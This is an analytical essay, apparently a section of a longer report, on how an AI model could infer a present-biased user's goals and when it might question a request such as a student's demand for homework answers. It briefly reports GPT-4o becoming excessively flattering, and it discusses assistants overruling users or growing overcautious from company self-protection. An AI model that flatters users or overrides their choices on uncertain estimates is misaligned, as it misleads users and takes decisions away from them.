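Skalse and Abate assume that the assistant knows how the person discounts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows nothing about the person's planner, the process that turns goals into actions. The observer has to infer both the planner and the rewards, and any rewards can fit the behavior if combined with a suitable planner.

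For someone who pays for a gym and stays home, three such explanations are:

- They always do what they want most at that moment, and they wanted to pay and stay home.
- They always do what they want least, and they hated both paying and staying home.
- They want nothing in particular and would behave the same way whatever their goals were.

All three are absurd, and the usual way to rule out absurd explanations is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. The absurd explanations are very simple by that measure, because each needs only a few lines of code beyond a description of the behavior, which any explanation has to contain in some form. A realistic explanation also has to specify which biases the person has, how strong they are and when they apply, so it will probably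 be longer.

The last step is only a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and the length of a program also depends on the programming language. Another of their arguments is harder to rebut. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the correct explanation and assume that the person pursues the opposite of their goals, the predicted behavior is the same and the program is hardly any longer. An assistant therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether its user likes or dislikes being healthy.

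Watching the person in more situations may not help, because the reversed explanation can fit their behavior in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions about each other all the time, which is why they often agree that someone is acting against their own interests.

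The β-δ formula is an assumption of this kind. Under it, people can give the future too little weight, but they can't pursue the opposite of what they want. That rules out all the absurd explanations except the first, in which the person wanted to pay and stay home. To rule out that one, an assistant needs to know something about what people usually want from a gym.

### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

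A developer might let a neural network learn how people plan instead of choosing a formula. Rohin Shah and three co-authors tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Learning how people plan could lead to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a network only approximates planning, and the resulting errors far outweighed the benefit. They recommended combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases.

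Networks have improved a lot since 2019, so the approximation errors may now be much smaller, but better networks don't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. As they explain, the method avoids this ambiguity only by also assuming either that people plan almost rationally or that the network can first learn from tasks whose rewards are known.

An assistant might have some tasks of the second kind. If a user will lose a $500 deposit unless they send a form by Friday, the assistant has a fair idea of what sending it is worth. How the user handles several such forms could show how they plan. But the assistant would have to assume they plan exercise the same way, and there is little evidence that a person's bias is the same across activities.

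### When a known bias helps

The naive gym user revealed more about the benefit than the resolute one, and this can happen with many other biases. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested eight biases on simulated people, because nobody knows real people's true rewards. In 20 randomly generated environments, a program was given the type and strength of a simulated person's bias and tried to infer from their actions which of 64 possible reward functions they had.

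For seven of the eight biases, including hyperbolic discounting, at least one strength of the bias made a person's goals easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's. This is because biased people with different goals act differently in situations where rational people may all act the same way.

In a simulation of drivers merging into traffic, goals were easier to infer when the drivers planned less far ahead. Each driver had one of four possible sets of goals, which a program tried to infer from the driving. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their goals, so the program could infer almost nothing about those goals. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Observing them reduced the uncertainty from four equally likely sets of goals to the equivalent of about two.

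These gains depend on a roughly correct model of the bias. When the program assumed that a biased person was rational apart from noise, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. Even assuming one kind of short-sightedness when the person had another helped.

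If this holds for real people, an assistant that assumes a β of 0.7 for a user whose β is 0.5 may still infer their goals better than one that assumes no bias. The simulations are less reassuring about a user who has no bias but whose costs vary, because a model with a β of 0.7 would be the wrong type of model for that user.

The results also seem more optimistic than Skalse and Abate's theorem. One reason is that Chan and colleagues greatly restricted the possible goals. In the random environments, only three of the ten situations could carry any reward, and each reward could take only four values. This leaves little room for a rival set of rewards that adds a reward in one situation and subtracts a larger one in the next. The program was given these restrictions, which is partly why it could identify the goals.

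### What a second environment adds

Another way to narrow down the rewards is to observe the same person under different conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that two environments are typically enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant, if they differ in the right way. Two people with the same rewards and suitably different discount factors would also be enough. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked condition that holds exactly when the data identify the rewards. Both papers concern people who discount at a constant rate.

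The gym example suggests that the idea can also work for someone with present bias, provided that the assistant knows how they discount. Suppose the gym adds a waiting day between buying a membership and using it. With the original rewards, the sophisticated person still expects to go home, so buying is still worth −1 to them. With the rival rewards, the unpleasantness of having a membership is now two days away, so it has a weight of ⅓. Buying is then worth 5 − 12/3 = 1, and the person usually buys. The waiting day thus lets the assistant distinguish two people who had behaved identically.

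The waiting day doesn't reveal the error in the economists' solution, in which exercise has an effort of 1 and no later benefit. Detecting it requires a choice made in advance. Suppose someone who already has a membership can book a non-cancellable session for the next day. With the original rewards, the booking is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, so they will usually make it. Under the economists' solution, it is worth −1/2.

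This approach assumes that only the conditions have changed. If the gym introduces the waiting day in January, when many people have just resolved to exercise, the person's goals may have changed too. Exclusion restrictions have the same weakness. Relying on two people who discount differently is even riskier, because it works only if they get exactly the same pleasure from everything.

Some assumptions avoid the difficulty by leaving out present bias. In *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, Cao, Wu and Xu (2024) consider an automated investment adviser that has to infer a client's tastes and how much weight the client gives to different dates. They proved that, under strict conditions, it can recover both from a complete description of how much the client would spend and invest at every level of wealth. But their model attaches each weight to a calendar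 date, not to a delay. A client who gives 2040 extra weight because a child will start college that year gives it that weight in both 2030 and 2039, and so never has a reason to abandon the plan. Someone with present bias gives extra weight to the current day, so the date they favor changes as time passes.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) showed that whether comparisons between short pieces of behavior identify people's goals can depend on what people are assumed to be judging. Unlimited comparisons identify rewards that lead to the right policy if people prefer whichever piece is closer to the best possible decisions, but may not if they prefer the one with more reward along the way. The first assumption requires people to recognize the best decision, and a present-biased user may recognize only what seems best at the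 moment they are asked.

It may be possible to predict an agent's behavior even when its rewards remain ambiguous. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, study an agent that plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again, much as a naive person with a short horizon would. In their model, penalties grow with the square of the action, and each situation depends linearly on the one before. They work out when the agent's actions identify its objective and when further observations add no information.

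Jin and colleagues also proved that all the objectives that fit the observed actions predict the same behavior in a much wider range of situations. For example, if an observer has seen the agent act in two situations that differ only in how tired it is, every objective that fits makes the same prediction for any other level of tiredness. For situations that differ in ways the observer has never seen, they derived a limit on how wrong a prediction can be.

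## How an assistant should act when the bias is only partly known

An assistant has to respond to requests even when its user's goals remain ambiguous. In the homework example, the finished answer is worth 4 to the student now, and the lesson is worth 1 now and L later, but this time the assistant doesn't know L. As before, δ = 1. We assume for simplicity that the student always picks whatever they value more at that moment.

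The student's request for the answer shows that 4 is more than 1 + βL, so L is below 3/β. By the long-run criterion, the lesson is better if L is above 3. If the student has no bias (β = 1), these two limits are the same, so the request shows that the answer is better for them. But if the student is biased, L could be between 3 and 3/β, where they ask for the answer even though the lesson would be better for them.

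Reddinger's estimates for choices that were unlikely and certain to count, 0.895 and 0.281, show how much the size of this range can vary.

| β | Doubtful range for L | Largest possible loss from giving the answer | Largest possible loss from insisting on the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 3 |
| 0.895 | 3 to 3.35 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3 to 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.281 | 3 to 10.7 | 7.7 | 3 |

The last column assumes that the lesson is at worst useless later (L = 0). If β is 0.895, the assistant can do little harm by giving the answer. If β is 0.281, the request is only weak evidence against the lesson, but it isn't evidence for it, since L could still be 0. However low β is, the assistant needs other information about L before it has a reason to overrule the student.

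### When the estimate changes the decision

Suppose that before the request, the assistant thought every L from 0 to 12 equally likely. The request rules out values above 3/β, so the remaining values average 1.5/β, and the lesson is better on average only if β is below 0.5. Insisting on the lesson would leave the student worse off by 1.3 on average if β is 0.895 and better off by 2.3 on average if β is 0.281.

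Reddinger's lower estimate is consistent with a true value of 0.65, in which case insisting would leave the student 0.7 worse off. The estimate shows that people in his experiment were biased, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant should insist.

A poor estimate of β may be enough if the assistant knows more about L. If earlier exam results show that L is at least 4 for students like this one, the lesson is better at any β. If the exam won't cover the topic and the student will never need it again, the answer is better at any β.

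Insisting may also annoy the student, or lead them to get the answer from another chatbot and learn nothing. The table leaves out these drawbacks. If they amount to 1, the average L has to exceed 4, which requires a β below 0.375.

### Collecting the evidence

With the student's consent, an assistant could collect better evidence over a term. Every Sunday, it would ask which kind of help the student wants with Thursday's homework and which kind they expect to want when Thursday comes. It would also ask how much they would pay to get the option they prefer, with payment due at the end of the term. On Thursday, it would ask again which kind of help they want and how much they would pay for it. A coin toss would then decide whether Sunday's or Thursday's answers take effect.

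Suppose a dollar at the end of the term is worth 1 to the student before discounting. On Sunday everything is in the future, so the student would pay L − 3 dollars for the lesson. On Thursday they feel the answer's advantage of 3 at once, while L and the payment are still in the future, so the lesson is worth L − 3/β dollars to them. With L = 5 and β = 0.5, they would pay $2 for the lesson on Sunday and $1 for the answer on Thursday.

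The difference between the two prices, here $3, equals 3(1/β − 1). L cancels, and over enough weeks good and bad days average out. If the average difference is between $2 and $4, β is between 0.43 and 0.6.

The assistant needs about 16 weeks of prices to get a range that narrow if the difference varies from week to week with a standard deviation of $2. After four weeks, it could only narrow β to between about 0.38 and 0.75. Real answers may be noisier than that, as the gym members' prices for incentives were. The calculation also assumes that the answer's immediate advantage is exactly 3. If it could be anything from 2 to 4, even 16 weeks of prices leave a range from 0.33 to 0.67.

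This calculation doesn't use the student's prediction, but the prediction helps the assistant decide what to offer. A student who plans to take the lesson and predicts that they will ask for the answer is aware of the problem. The assistant should also check the student's forecasts of how hard the lesson will be, because underestimating the difficulty would distort Sunday's price.

### Acting on a range

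One Thursday the teacher sets extra homework that the student hasn't planned for. The student asks for the answer, and the assistant asks what they would pay for it. If the price is p, then L = 3/β − p. With β between 0.43 and 0.6, the result depends on p as follows:

| Price the student would pay for the answer | L if β = 0.6 | L if β = 0.43 | Better option in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 | 6 | Lesson |
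| $3 | 2 | 4 | Depends on β |
| $4.50 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Answer |

A cautious rule is to depart from the request only if doing so is better for every β in the range. In the first row, the assistant would start with the lesson, explain why, and leave the answer one click away. In the last row, it would give the answer. In the middle row, it would ask a question or make an offer.

For homework of the same kind, the assistant can apply this rule without calculating β. The lesson is better whenever the student would pay less for the answer than the usual difference between their Sunday and Thursday prices. The assistant needs β only for a different kind of task, such as an essay, where having the work done saves the student much more effort. It must then also assume that the student's β is the same for both kinds of task.

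Under the cautious rule, the assistant always complies if the range of possible values for β includes 1, because a student with β = 1 is consistent and is right to want the answer they ask for. The assistant must therefore rule out β = 1 before it can do anything other than comply, and it can't do that with most of the data in earlier sections. Strack and Taubinsky's reanalysis of the work experiment, for example, left a range from 0.66 to 1.12. An assistant that doesn't understate its uncertainty will therefore do what users ask most of the time.

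A large possible loss to the student is a good reason for the assistant to ask them a question before giving the answer, even if it isn't a good enough reason to refuse. Suppose β could be anything from 0.3 to 1 and the student would pay $1 for the answer. L is then between 2 and 9, so giving the answer could leave the student worse off by as much as 6, while insisting on the lesson could leave them worse off by at most 1. A friend who knew this might well push for the lesson, and one could object that an assistant that doesn't is too timid. That objection would be decisive if the assistant could only obey or overrule the student. But it can also ask, or offer a delay, and these do little harm when they turn out to be unnecessary.

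### Asking, waiting and complying

The simplest question the assistant can ask is whether the student still wants the answer, given that they preferred the lesson on Sunday. Asking helps if the student had forgotten the exam or didn't know what the lesson was worth. In the β-δ model, it doesn't change the choice of a student who already knows L and is choosing only between the answer and the lesson.

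A reminder can help a naive student who wrongly expects to do the lesson later. Suppose β = 0.5 and L = 7, and the student could also take the answer now and do the lesson on Saturday, with an effort of 4. Today the lesson is worth 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5. The answer followed by Saturday's lesson is worth 4 + 0.5 × (−4 + 7) = 5.5, so the naive student takes the answer. On Saturday the lesson is worth −4 + 3.5 = −0.5, so they skip it. Now suppose the assistant points out that the student skipped the last nine Saturday lessons. If the student believes this will happen again, they compare the answer alone, worth 4, with the lesson now, worth 4.5, and take the lesson. A sophisticated student has already made that comparison and will find the reminder annoying.

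The assistant could also offer the lesson now but the answer only tomorrow. A student with a β of 0.5 and an L of 5 then compares 3.5 with 0.5 × 4 = 2 and takes the lesson. But this delay overcorrects if L is only 2.5, because the student compares 2.25 with 2 and takes the lesson even though the answer is better in the long run. The assistant avoids this by delaying both options equally, so that β cancels.

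It isn't clear how long the delay has to be. Five minutes made a difference to thirsty people choosing juice, but a student may still regard homework help in an hour as immediate. A delay is also of little use if the homework is due tonight.

A reversible commitment builds on the same idea. On Sunday the student chooses the lesson for Thursday, but can switch to the answer without penalty by giving an hour's notice. A sophisticated student may ask for this, and a naive one has no strong reason to refuse it. Once they accept, it works equally well for both, because their behavior on Thursday depends on β, not β̂. A consistent student who has had a bad day waits at most an hour for the answer.

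This is safer than a penalty, which a partially naive student may accept and then incur. It is also weaker, because the commitment fails if the student can give notice an hour ahead and already feels tempted by then.

If the student still wants the answer after all this, the assistant should give it properly. A deliberately vague answer would deceive the student and spoil the record of what they chose. The assistant can raise the matter again on Sunday.

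### Borrowing the average person's bias

Collecting prices for 16 weeks is a lot to ask, so a developer may prefer to use a published average. Suppose half of all students are consistent (β = 1) and half have a β of 0.5, and that L is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 12 in both groups. The average β is then 0.75, although no student has that value.

A consistent student asks for the answer when L is below 3, or a quarter of the time, while a biased student asks when L is below 6, or half the time. A student who asks is therefore biased with probability two thirds, so the request is evidence of bias. But half of the biased students who ask have an L below 3 and are right to want the answer. An assistant that overruled everyone who asked would be wrong two times out of three and would leave them worse off by 0.5 on average.

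An average is more useful for decisions that affect everyone, such as whether to offer a Sunday planning feature. The vaccinators' tailored contracts show that individual estimates can work too, but those came from each worker's own choices in the same job.

### When users have to train the system themselves

In many products, the user has to find a way to show the system what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to engage with an item, but how long they stay depends on impulse. The system learns from this behavior and tries to maximize engagement.

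Suppose a user spends 10 minutes on each tempting item and 4 minutes on each item that is worth more to them. If they turn down 60 percent of the tempting items, those items also average 4 minutes per item shown, so they have to turn down more than 60 percent before the system gets more of their time by showing the better items. Each refusal means giving up whatever pleasure the item would have brought. Other users with different tastes make it harder to shift the system toward the better items, because they influence what it shows by default.

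Shirali proves that users can steer the system only if they look far enough ahead, and that otherwise the system steers them. Present bias would make this worse, as a simplified case shows. Suppose turning down one tempting item lowers the user's utility by 2 now but makes every later item worth 1 more. A user who discounts each further item by a constant factor γ gains from refusing if γ/(1 − γ) is above 2, so γ must be above 0.67. Shirali's model doesn't include present bias in the decision to engage, but a present-bias factor β of 0.5 would raise the threshold to 0.8, making the users who most need to retrain the system the least willing to turn down the item.

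Shirali also finds that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click, greatly reduces the foresight that users need. In the simplified case, a button that takes an effort of 0.5 would lower the threshold to 0.33, or to 0.5 for the present-biased user. Designers of assistants could easily add such a signal, for example a button for replies that the user enjoyed but doesn't want more of.

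### Questions that change the answer

The Sunday questions assume that the student has a preference for the assistant to find. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people partly form their preferences through interaction, and that asking about a preference already influences it. They distinguish immediate wants, goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and broader values, and they expect all of these to change over time. They think developers should control how a system influences these changes, aiming for ones that people endorse on reflection and setting limits on manipulation.

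Asking students what they want may change their behavior, which is a serious problem for the procedure. A student who tells an assistant every Sunday that they want to learn may start to think of themselves as someone who takes lessons. If that changes their choices on Thursday, the estimate of β will change too. The change could be good, but the estimate would no longer describe the student as they were before the questions. A developer could check for this effect by skipping the questions in randomly chosen weeks and comparing what students ask for on Thursday in weeks with and without them.

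The proposal is less helpful about which preferences should prevail. Kanwal and Tran describe present bias as one way preferences change, and reflective endorsement as one sign of a good change. But a student who reflects on Sunday and again on Thursday may endorse different preferences, so a developer still has to choose a welfare criterion.

### What OpenAI wants its models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 addresses this conflict in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI wants its models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. It rejects models that optimize for immediate approval, as well as models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, which it describes as "risking paternalism or worse".

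OpenAI's examples are a user who might regret sending an angry email and one who might realize that a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments. The model may raise such points, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI defines supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

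This fits well with asking questions and offering reversible commitments. It rarely permits overruling a user because of an estimated β, which is a prediction however good the data. The Sunday plan is different because the student actually made that decision. The passage doesn't settle what a model should do when a user has made two conflicting decisions.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't help a model learn to handle hard cases. The angry email example arguably has this weakness, since most people would welcome one question before sending such an email, and answering takes a few seconds. A student who asks for answers every Thursday is a harder case, because they would get the same question every week.

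Anthropic has a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. Rules are easier for outsiders to check. Good character may be more useful in cases no rule anticipated, but users would find it harder to predict when a model guided by character will question a request.

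A company's document also doesn't guarantee how its models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering even though the Spec prohibited this. A flattering model is likely to fail in this situation, because agreeing to the student's request is the easiest way to please them.

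### The adviser's own time preference

An assistant that lacks good data on L might estimate it from general knowledge. But language models differ in how they weigh the present against the future, and developers can change this.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, asked an open model, Qwen3-32B, to advise a user who could take one sum now or another later. The delays ranged from an hour to ten years, and the later sum was between 1 and 100 times the earlier one. The researchers then shifted the model's advice without retraining it. They had recorded its internal activity on short-term and long-term answers to other questions, and they added or subtracted the average difference while it wrote. The results at the strongest setting were:

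| Shift | Ratio of later to earlier sum at which the advice changes | Share of replies advising the user to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | 8.34 | 36.3% |
| None | 2.67 | 54.7% |
| Toward the long term | 1.12 | 80.4% |

The ratios are averages over all delays, and the effect was strongest for long delays. Random changes of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects. But the strongest setting was a drastic intervention, and Mráz and Shenk caution that the difference they used may also reflect other things, such as how abstract an answer is. The model also knew nothing about the user. A good human adviser would have asked about debts and interest rates before recommending either sum.

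Without any such intervention, models may be more patient than the people they advise. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports discount rates below 0.005 for the models tested on a standard questionnaire, compared with about 0.013 for people. If these are daily rates on a hyperbolic curve, as is usual for this questionnaire, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a typical person and at least $87 to the models. These rates don't separate present bias from ordinary impatience. The models' rates were also unstable, since reasoning step by step made a small Qwen model less patient and a larger one more patient.

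The same researchers offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and in some cases set a deadline that only the first option could meet. The small Qwen model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending on the order of the options. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time.

So the better models can handle a deadline, but they may still be too patient on a user's behalf. A model that discounts less than the student will value the lesson highly and could mistake the student's ordinary impatience for bias. An assistant should therefore rely on the student's own prices when it has them. Otherwise, its developer can at least check whether reordering the options changes the advice.

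### Paternalism and the company's interest

A student might reasonably object to an assistant questioning a request for homework help. The best reply is that the student set up the arrangement and can end it. But if the student can switch off the Sunday plan instantly, they will do so on the Thursdays when it would have helped. If they have to give notice, the assistant is enforcing their earlier wishes over their present ones. An hour's notice seems defensible for homework. It would be much harder to defend for a user who needs money for rent or wants to contact a doctor, and an assistant should act on such requests at once.

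An assistant is also more likely to wrongly overrule some people than others. People who are short of cash or have unpredictable jobs will often change plans for good reasons, and a model that ignores these reasons will produce a low estimate of β. The bed-net estimates may have this problem. An assistant that acted on such estimates would overrule poor users more often than rich ones, even though poor users may have better reasons for refusing to pay now.

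The company that runs the assistant has its own stake in the advice. OpenAI (2025) listed protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of an earlier version of the Spec, which could make a model more cautious than its user would want. Revenue can also distort the advice. Shirali mentions a chatbot that charges for each call, and a therapy chatbot whose validating replies prolong conversations while delaying progress. A company that charges by the message earns more from a long lesson than from a short answer, and it can defend the lesson as serving the student's long-run interest.

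When identification is weak, the same choices fit many values of β, so a company can pick the assumptions that give the value it prefers, and no data will contradict it. The company should therefore commit to its assumptions before it knows how they affect revenue, and publish them. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues more generally that public clarity about how models behave matters for fairness and safety.

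Benthall and Shekman list duties that the law does not yet impose on AI assistants but might. These include avoiding conflicts of interest, disclosing potential ones, making the system's objective transparent and asking users for adequate input. Fiduciary duties also let a client challenge an agent's conduct afterwards, so an assistant would need to record each time it departed from a request and why. An auditor could use these records to check whether the assistant holds users to plans that cost the company that runs it money, such as canceling a subscription, as readily as to plans that earn the company money.
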